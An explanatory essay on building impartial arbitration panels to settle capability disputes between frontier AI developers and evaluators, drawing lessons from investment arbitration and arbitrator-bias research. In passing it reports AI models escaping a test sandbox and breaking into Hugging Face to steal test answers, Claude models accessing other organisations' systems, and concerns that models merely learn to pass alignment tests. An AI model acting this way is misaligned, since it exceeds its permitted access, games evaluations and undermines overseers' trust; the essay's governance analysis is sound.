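# Designing impartial panels to settle disputes between AI developers and evaluators

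## What a capability dispute is and how an arbitral tribunal works

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, test each new model for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Outside evaluators test the same models or review the developers' claims. The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer may have to delay the model's release or restrict who can use it. There appears to be no neutral body to decide which side is right. Anyone setting one up would have to choose which disputes it hears, who appoints its members, what they must disclose, how they take evidence and who can review their decisions. Governments and foreign companies have faced most of these choices for decades in investment arbitration, where a company sues a state before a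 temporary tribunal, and their cases have left a large public record.

### How evaluators reach a finding

A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion that a model can, or cannot, do something that could cause severe harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before and after release. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff begin with a risk model that sets out who might do harm, by what route, and which obstacle an AI model could remove. They then pick test tasks. Letting a model attempt a large-scale attack would itself be dangerous, so the tasks are often proxies. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must find a marker hidden in a target computer system. A proxy can be a poor measure of the real capability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association,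 says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that reviewers need to check whether such exercises test real offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles.

The next step is elicitation, the attempt to draw out the model's best performance. A model that has the ability to do a task can still fail it because the prompt was poor, it had no tools, or its developer trained it to refuse. AISI's testers therefore rewrite prompts, adjust the settings that control the model's output, train it further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards, and build software around it that gives it access to files or the internet. AISI does not think these methods come close to what a determined user could achieve. OpenAI takes a similar view. Its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to treat any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

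Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended network is able to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools, so it may understate the model's ability. Testers can also overstate ability by tuning their methods on the same tasks that they later score, and a developer would be right to complain about this. AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate for that reason.

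Human experts, or a second AI model using the experts' marking scheme, score the attempts, and testers compare the scores with those of people or other models. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. AISI wanted to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold, but described this as a longer-term ambition. Until someone does this, testers have to judge whether a result crosses a threshold.

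A recent case shows how much judgement a capability rating requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it put together a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it got past the defences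 of both. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

In this instance, OpenAI concluded that its own model met the threshold. But the threshold doesn't specify a number of systems. OpenAI accepted a browser and an operating system as enough, and another reader of the same evidence could question whether two systems are "many".

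Public and private evaluators have since tested GPT-6 Astra differently. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got through in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, though it ran the test with the models' safeguards off and a misconfiguration affected the set-up. The private evaluator Irregular used other tasks, on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. These results are compatible, but someone who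 saw only Irregular's "Elite" results might have reached a more cautious finding than someone who saw only AISI's 23 successes.

Other evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, also review developers' reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists both a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic. An evaluator who checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria is an auditor. A capability dispute arises when a developer and an evaluator or auditor have seen each other's evidence and still disagree about what the model can do, or about whether its capabilities cross the threshold.

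### The proposal to arbitrate

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information. Such work is currently done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, they write, and the developer has substantial influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Their scheme would also protect developers, who could correct factual errors in a draft, supply evidence the auditors had missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The developer's objections would go into the final record where appropriate. Any remaining disagreements should go to "structured escalation pathways", "such as arbitration", that do not delay the audit much. Disputes about redactions in a published report would also go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting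 body once one exists.

They leave open who would appoint the arbitrators, what the arbitrators could see, how fast they would rule and whether the developer would have to obey. Brundage and colleagues do propose an "auditor of auditors", based on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, to set standards and withdraw accreditation. But that body would oversee the quality of auditors, and a developer can disagree with a competent auditor.

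A later proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), concerns audits of research done by AI systems inside a developer. Contributors who disagree with an audit's findings, or their managers, could appeal to an "audit review board", which would look at the evidence, including notes or recordings of the audit, and could assign a different team to do a new audit. The proposal gives little detail on who would sit on the board, and it leaves the consequences of a failed audit to each developer's safety framework.

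### How an investment tribunal works

In investment arbitration, the claimant is a foreign investor and the respondent is the state where it invested. Suppose a company builds a mine and the government seizes it without paying. The company may not trust the local courts, and a treaty between its home country and the host state often gives it an alternative. *Qualified Investment Arbitrators?*, by the arbitrator van den Berg, describes the typical treaty as having two parts. One protects investors, for example against unfair treatment or expropriation without adequate compensation. The other lets them take the state to arbitration if it breaks those rules. There were roughly 2,700 such treaties when he wrote. The investor needs no contract with the state, because the state consented to arbitration in the treaty.

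Many of these cases go to a World Bank body, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). ICSID administers the cases, and a separate tribunal decides each one. Under the default rule in *Chapter IV* of the convention that created ICSID, each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If the tribunal is still incomplete 90 days after ICSID sends notice that it has registered the case, either side can ask the chairman of ICSID's governing council to appoint the missing arbitrators. The parties can agree on a different method, and ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment* gives them 60 days to do so before either can insist on the default. Sometimes the two party-appointed arbitrators choose the third.

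An arbitrator appointed by one party must still be impartial, though van den Berg says some do not take this requirement seriously. Such appointments are common. From 1972 to the end of 2025, ICSID (2026) counts 1,029 appointments by claimants and 993 by respondents, compared with 508 made jointly by the parties, 196 by co-arbitrators or conciliators, and 1,131 by ICSID itself. These totals include conciliators and members of the committees that hear requests for annulment, as well as tribunal members.

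The parties advance the money for the proceedings, and a case can end if they don't. Missing advances ended 10% of the ICSID arbitrations that closed by settlement or discontinuance. Some parties get the money from an outside funder. In the year to June 2026, 12% of new cases included a disclosure of third-party funding, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026), a law firm's analysis of ICSID's figures.

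A tribunal's decision, called the award, usually settles whether the state must pay and how much. Tribunals decided 66% of the ICSID arbitrations that had concluded by the end of 2025. In 49% of those, the tribunal upheld at least part of the investor's claims, and in 29% it rejected all of them on the merits. In another 20% it held that it had no jurisdiction, meaning no authority to hear the case, and in the last 2% it found the claims plainly without legal merit. Investors received no damages in 55% of decided cases. An ICSID award binds both sides, and neither can appeal on the merits. The loser can seek annulment, which cancels an award for serious defects of procedure or authority without rehearing the case. Such requests rarely succeed. Of 523 awards under the ICSID Convention, committees had annulled 17 in part and nine in full.

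### Using the record for AI disputes

The record is useful partly because it is large. ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026. UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, counts 1,463 treaty-based cases inside and outside ICSID by the end of 2025, all in a public, searchable database. Published awards and ICSID's case database also show who sat on many of these tribunals, and the same people are often appointed again. First-time appointees received only 8% of ICSID appointments in the year to June 2026, so researchers can follow one arbitrator through many cases and appointing parties.

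Figures for single years are less reliable. The share of decided cases in which investors won something fell from 57% to 37% between the 2025 and 2026 financial years, but HSF Kramer warns that this may be chance because there were so few cases.

Designers of AI panels can only draw lessons from this record by inference, and in five respects that inference is a large one.

AI disputes depend more on contested facts than on law. So do investment cases, which van den Berg estimates are about 80% facts and 20% law, but the facts are of a different kind. An investment tribunal mostly reconstructs what a government did and what the investor lost as a result. An AI panel would have to judge what a model could do in conditions that may never have been tested, using methods that experts have not agreed on. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these tests lack technical standards, which makes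 their results hard to compare. But an AI panel could ask for another test, an advantage over an investment tribunal, which cannot repeat the events it is judging.

A capability dispute needs a far shorter timetable than an ICSID arbitration, which takes 47 months on average from registration to conclusion. Only 8% of ICSID arbitrations finish within a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a model and the software around it change. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, and by Constantin's account OpenAI launched the model about a week later. ICSID allows 90 days for seating a tribunal, which is many times longer than the gap between those tests and the launch.

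Much of the evidence is secret. Developers guard model internals and training methods, and evaluators guard their test questions because a developer could spoil the test by training a model on them. In fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may themselves be hazardous, and AISI says that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. Investment tribunals issue confidentiality orders, but protecting a company's documents from its opponent is easier than handling instructions for a weapon.

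The pool of experts is very small. Van den Berg complains of a shortage in investment arbitration too, but that field can draw on law professors, former judges, retired diplomats and officials, practising lawyers, and arbitrators who move over from commercial cases. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can assess frontier AI rigorously and securely. Most people who could judge a dispute over elicitation probably work for a developer or an evaluator, or did until recently. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between industry and auditing, and a panel would draw on the same few people.

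A wrong ruling can do the most harm to people outside the case. If a panel wrongly clears a model that is then used in a cyberattack, the victims will have had no part in the hearing. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI in general exposes outsiders to risks they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. Investment awards also affect outsiders, since taxpayers fund the damages, but the state takes part in the case and is accountable to those taxpayers, at least in principle. A developer and a private evaluator are not accountable to the public in this way. A government evaluator such as AISI narrows this gap, but only for citizens of its own country.

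## Sorting the disputes: what developers and evaluators disagree about

A panel must first decide which disputes it will hear. The public disagreements of 2026 were about four things: whether a developer's evidence supported its conclusion, whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, what the words of a safety framework required, and whether a regulator was right to overrule a developer. Most mixed questions of fact, which experts could answer, with questions about how much risk is acceptable, which a legislature should decide.

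### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report covered the risk that a model could automate research and development (R&D) in AI or another dangerous field. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already maxed out most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

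In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". People who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers, and noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

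Five people had at first given a different answer. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one with no direct answer. In its original review, METR classed the miscount as a significant issue, but not one that changed the conclusion.

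METR also disagreed with a step in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the danger to rule out. METR pointed out that AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Without this additional evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

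METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then finished two versions of the review. One covered Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The other assumed Anthropic would correct the survey count, as METR expected. METR kept its objections to the survey's design in both versions and recommended changes, which Anthropic was free to accept or reject. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but did not.

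An October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report followed a similar course. Misalignment here means the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited abilities and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's comments on the draft review led to small changes in wording and method, but not to the conclusions.

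In both cases the two sides agreed on the answer, so a ruling would not have changed what Anthropic did with its models. The quality of the reasoning still matters because a developer will use the same methods on its next model, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic expected staff assessments of this kind to become "substantially more ambiguous".

A panel could have settled the survey count quickly, just by reading the answers. It could also have ruled that a survey with a lowest option of "<50%" cannot establish a much smaller probability. To decide whether Anthropic's evidence as a whole showed a "very low" risk, it would first have needed a definition of "very low".

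### Whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that under the new wording, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI rather than another input, such as more computing power.

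In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling. METR read a private version that was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered this more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

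METR published that review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. The same day, it published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several readings, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

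Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's study or seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

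Anthropic could have made a reasonable case to a panel. Its threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress, but METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Including that stretch could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. METR could have replied that the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, and that a company that "may imminently meet" a threshold is close to expecting to meet it.

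The harder problem is that METR's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of two. An evaluator could argue that an early warning is only useful if it comes while the answer is still uncertain. The developer could answer that if any plausible estimate above two counts as a crossing, the real threshold is much lower than two. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide how sure a developer must be that it is below the line, because more benchmark scores might narrow the range of estimates but cannot settle that question.

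OpenAI faced a similar dispute in July 2026 with critics who had no inside access. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts said the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has blown past its own internal red lines*). At that level, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

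Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, asked OpenAI whether it disputed the designation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models met the framework's threshold, since they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he also saw a way for OpenAI to disagree, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have used the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

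OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the "Critical" level. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating later in the year, to GPT-6 Astra, so it had not applied the label to the models involved in the break-in.

AISI's December test gives some support to OpenAI's position on GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol never got through the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra and its successor got through. But failure on one network is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and AISI's comparison does not include the unreleased model from July. A panel could have asked for the same test to be run on that model, but the outside experts had no power to ask for it.

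### What a safety framework's words require

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework, after the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Both sides accepted that the model had reached "High" for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical", because OpenAI had said so. They disagreed about what OpenAI then had to do.

The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards against misalignment for any model with high cyber risk, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that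 the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. Calvin said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

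A panel could take these questions in order. It would first decide whether the framework, as it stood on the day of release, made the safeguards depend on autonomy. If it did not, OpenAI should have had the safeguards in place, and the panel would not need to measure autonomy. If it did, the panel would look at the test results.

OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm through misalignment. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. Courts often read an unclear term in a contract against the side that drafted it. A panel could adopt that rule, though a developer might respond by writing vaguer commitments or fewer of them.

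This kind of dispute has legal consequences in California, where SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks or face possible fines. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI had meanwhile released the model, relying on its own interpretation. In July Johnston raised the matter again, arguing that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly did have long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were.

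Encode and the Midas Project had not tested the models, so they are not evaluators in the ordinary sense. That matters less in a dispute about wording, because anyone can read a published framework. A panel that heard only developers and their chosen evaluators would have missed this case. A panel's rules could let outside groups bring claims about published commitments, with an early check to reject weak ones.

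### When a regulator overrules a developer

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

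Whether a panel could have helped depends on what the department had found and what chance it gave Anthropic to respond before acting. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. The developer has to see a finding to contest it, and a panel can review it only if it is in writing. The rules for such cases would therefore have to require the regulator to name the capability it fears and show its evidence, confidentially if necessary.

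A regulator may reasonably say that it has to act before a hearing when the danger is urgent. The hearing could be held while the order is in force. The models were unavailable for 19 days, which is long enough for a short hearing.

Of all these disputes, this one most resembles investment arbitration, because a company is objecting to an act of state. The usual remedy in investment arbitration is money, paid years later, but a developer in Anthropic's position would mainly want its models back on the market, and the public would want to know whether they were safe. The panel could say whether the models had the capability that the regulator named. The government, which is accountable to voters and the courts, should decide whether that capability justified taking them off the market.

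### When the evaluator is at fault

Developers also have complaints about evaluations. The clearest example from 2026 is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

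If an evaluator had treated those break-ins as proof that Claude would knowingly attack a real target, Anthropic would have had a strong objection, but the break-ins would still be evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic also made a mistake when its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed another set in which Claude had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

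A set-up error in AISI's December test gave OpenAI's models extra access at the start. OpenAI had little reason to object because it had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". A developer that denied having a "Critical" model could fairly have asked AISI to repeat the test without the error.

Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR ran a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement drew on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, but a critic could say that it had partly relied on the company it was evaluating.

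No developer in these disputes publicly showed that an evaluator's capability finding was false. The evaluators may have been right, but developers often see a draft first, as Anthropic did with METR's reviews, and can point out mistakes before anyone else reads it. The public record probably understates how often evaluators are wrong, so a panel's designer shouldn't assume that most complaints from developers will be weak.

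### What a panel can settle

A more basic objection is that many risk claims are too vague for anyone to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them.

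Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the difficulty. One main claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". One supporting claim is that Anthropic's particular training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. A panel could ask Anthropic how several arguments of that strength add up to "very unlikely". But without numbers, or an agreed way to combine the arguments, the panel would have trouble saying that the answer was wrong.

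Cotra would rather have outside researchers investigate the big open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. METR does investigations of this kind, so Cotra has a professional interest in the proposal, but the proposal would also expose METR's work to more criticism.

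Her argument is a good reason to keep broad claims about loss of control away from a panel for now. It applies less to narrower disputes. A panel could decide whether a survey respondent answered a question, whether a framework makes safeguards depend on autonomy, or whether a model can get through a particular network. It could also send vague claims back to be made more precise, asking the developer what result would show that a claim is wrong. If the panel ruled on vague claims, it would in effect be inventing safety standards case by case, before the science was ready and without a mandate to do so.

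Some questions are about values, so even perfect evidence would not settle them. The table separates these from the questions a panel could take on.

| Dispute | What a panel could decide | What lawmakers should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a conclusion | Whether the data are accurate and support the probability the developer states | How low the risk of a catastrophe has to be |
| Crossing a threshold | Whether the model can do what the threshold describes | Where the threshold should be, and how much doubt is enough to require safeguards |
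| Words of a framework | What the text required on the day of release | Whether developers may write and change their own commitments |
| Regulator's order | Whether the model has the capability the regulator named | Whether that capability justifies withdrawing the model |

Developers currently answer many of the questions in the right-hand column themselves, through their safety frameworks. A panel can hold a company to the threshold it chose, but a correct ruling will still leave the public exposed if that threshold is too lax, or needlessly delay a useful model if it is too strict. Letting the panel make those choices would be worse, because its members would be experts in testing models whom nobody had elected to decide how much danger other people should accept.

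Disputes about published wording and about thresholds with a defined test are the most promising cases to start with. Disputes over a developer's reasoning could follow where the developer has stated its conclusion precisely enough. Cases against a regulator would need the regulator's consent or a law.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires added safeguards once a model can complete at least 50% of a certain class of cybersecurity tasks. The developer and an outside evaluator both test the model on the same sample of 40 tasks from that class, with one scored attempt at each. The developer's version of the model succeeds on 12, or 30%. The evaluator uses stronger elicitation, with better software tools and extra training on similar tasks, and the model succeeds on 22, or 55%. The developer says the model is below the threshold and wants to release it, but the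 evaluator says it is above the threshold.

With only 40 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks could account for part of either score. A standard way to allow for this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual approximation is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the evaluator's result, that gives 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or 0.55 ± 0.15. The 50% threshold is well inside this interval of about 40% to 70%. A model with a true success rate of 45%, below the threshold, would still score 22 or more out of 40 about 13% of the time. The evaluator's result alone therefore does not settle the matter. If the success rate stayed at 55%, the evaluator would need roughly 380 tasks to raise the bottom of the interval to 50%.

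The same formula gives the developer an interval of about 16% to 44%, which is entirely below the threshold. But this interval applies only to the model as the developer prompted and equipped it, because the formula accounts for luck in the sample of tasks and not for weak elicitation. If the two results are treated as independent, the 25-percentage-point gap between them has an interval of about 4 to 46 points, so the evaluator's methods probably drew out more of the model's ability.

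Each side has a fair complaint. The evaluator says the developer tested a weakened version of the model, and that a determined attacker would use tools at least as good as the evaluator's. The developer suspects that the extra training used tasks too close to the 40 in the test, so that the model had in effect practised the answers. The developer also points out that its framework does not specify how much elicitation a test should include.

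## Whether the parties should appoint the adjudicators

Under the usual rules of investment arbitration, the developer and the evaluator in that invented case would each appoint one of the three arbitrators. The developer would probably look for someone who thinks the evaluator's extra training went too far, and the evaluator for someone who thinks a real attacker would go further. Both appointees would have a duty to be impartial, but each side would have chosen its appointee hoping for a favorable vote.

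### The argument among arbitrators

Jan Paulsson, a prominent critic of letting each party appoint an arbitrator, calls the practice a "moral hazard", meaning that it tempts people to misbehave. Brower and Rosenberg, who disagree with him, set out his argument in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. Paulsson says parties like appointing arbitrators mainly because they expect their nominee to help them win. He would have the two sides choose every arbitrator jointly, or have a neutral body choose them from an existing list of qualified people. Hans Smit, another critic, wanted to ban party-appointed arbitrators unless they openly acted as advocates. The Netherlands has dropped party-appointed arbitrators from its model investment treaty.

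Brower and Rosenberg reply that parties trust a tribunal more if they helped to create it. A losing party may then be less likely to attack the result, and no institution can judge how far a party will trust a particular arbitrator. They also distrust lists, because candidates would need connections with governments or with the institution to get onto one. They doubt that a biased nominee helps much, since the other two members will discount the views of an obvious partisan. They add that party appointment goes back at least to the Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Britain. Its age shows that governments have long wanted it, but not that it is fair.

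Survey evidence supports the point about trust. *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) cites a survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner in which 79% of respondents said that appointing an arbitrator gives a party more confidence in the process. Two-thirds wanted to keep the practice, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments.

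But people other than the parties also need to trust a tribunal. Rogers criticises defenders of party appointment for caring mostly about how it looks to the parties. The public may see it differently. *Behavioural Economics and ISDS Reform* describes experiments by Marceddu and Ortolani in which members of the public viewed a ruling more favourably when told it came from a "court".

Rogers takes neither side. She thinks most of the empirical claims against party-appointed arbitrators are "deeply flawed both in their substance and methodology". Because the law often allows more than one answer, every arbitrator relies partly on something else, so she would rather ask which biases are acceptable than whether any exist. She also thinks party-appointed arbitrators can help prevent groupthink, in which a small group that values politeness and consensus talks itself into a bad decision. One remedy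 is to make a member argue against whatever the others agree on, and she thinks a party's nominee can do this while also balancing the other side's nominee and making the tribunal more representative.

Most people in this debate have a professional stake in it. In *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators* (2014), Rogers observed that researchers in this field often have ties to people in it or settled views about it, and tend to attach reform proposals to their findings. That is a good reason to examine how each study reached its result.

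### Two kinds of slant

A nominee can lean towards the appointing party for two reasons. The party picks someone who already leans its way (the selection effect). Knowing which party appointed them can also shift a nominee's judgement, whatever their earlier views and even if they are trying to be neutral (the affiliation effect).

Past votes cannot easily separate selection from affiliation. Suppose, hypothetically, that investors' nominees vote for the investor in 65% of cases and states' nominees do so in 45%. Selection could explain the whole gap if some arbitrators would vote for investors 65% of the time and others 45%, whoever appointed them, and each side picks the kind it prefers. Affiliation could explain it equally well if all arbitrators would vote for investors 55% of the time without knowing who had appointed them, and knowing moves each of them ten points towards the appointer.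 Both explanations produce the same voting record, but hiding the appointer's identity from the nominee would close the gap only if affiliation caused it.

Real voting records are even harder to interpret because some claims are stronger than others. If investors with strong claims also hire the best lawyers, and those lawyers favour certain arbitrators, then those arbitrators will often vote for investors because the claims were good. Comparing the same arbitrator's votes under different appointers would help only partly, because parties choose arbitrators to suit particular cases. If an arbitrator reads one treaty clause broadly, investors may appoint them in disputes over that clause and states may appoint them in others.

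### The experiment

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, avoided these problems by assigning appointments at random. They surveyed professional arbitrators around the world and gave each a short description of a hypothetical arbitration. They told some that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that their appointment was blind, meaning they did not know which side had chosen them. Each arbitrator then said how the two parties should share the costs of the arbitration.

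Participants received one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average beforehand. The strength of the case could not explain a difference either, because the dispute was hypothetical and nobody had chosen an arbitrator to suit it. Any gap larger than chance would produce must therefore come from knowing who made the appointment.

*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a November 2016 Wolters Kluwer post describing the results, reports that among 266 participants, those who thought a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party bear costs. In the published article, Puig and Strezhnev conclude that professional arbitrators are subject to affiliation effects.

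If the 266 participants were split evenly between the two versions, a gap of 20 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. So the effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

The question about costs matters because the sums are large. By May 2020, investors were spending an average of $6.4 million on their side of a case and states $4.7 million, according to The Practice's *How Counsel Shape Arbitral Outcomes* (2026). But arbitrators have a lot of discretion on this question, so bias can affect their answer more easily than it could a finding about whether a government seized a mine on a certain date. The experiment does not show that nominees would get such facts wrong.

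The participants had nothing at stake, and it is hard to know which way this biased the result. A real appointment brings a fee and perhaps the hope of another one, which could make arbitrators more loyal to the party that appointed them, but it also brings months of evidence and a reputation to protect, which could reduce that loyalty. The survey respondents may also differ from the small group of arbitrators who sit on most tribunals.

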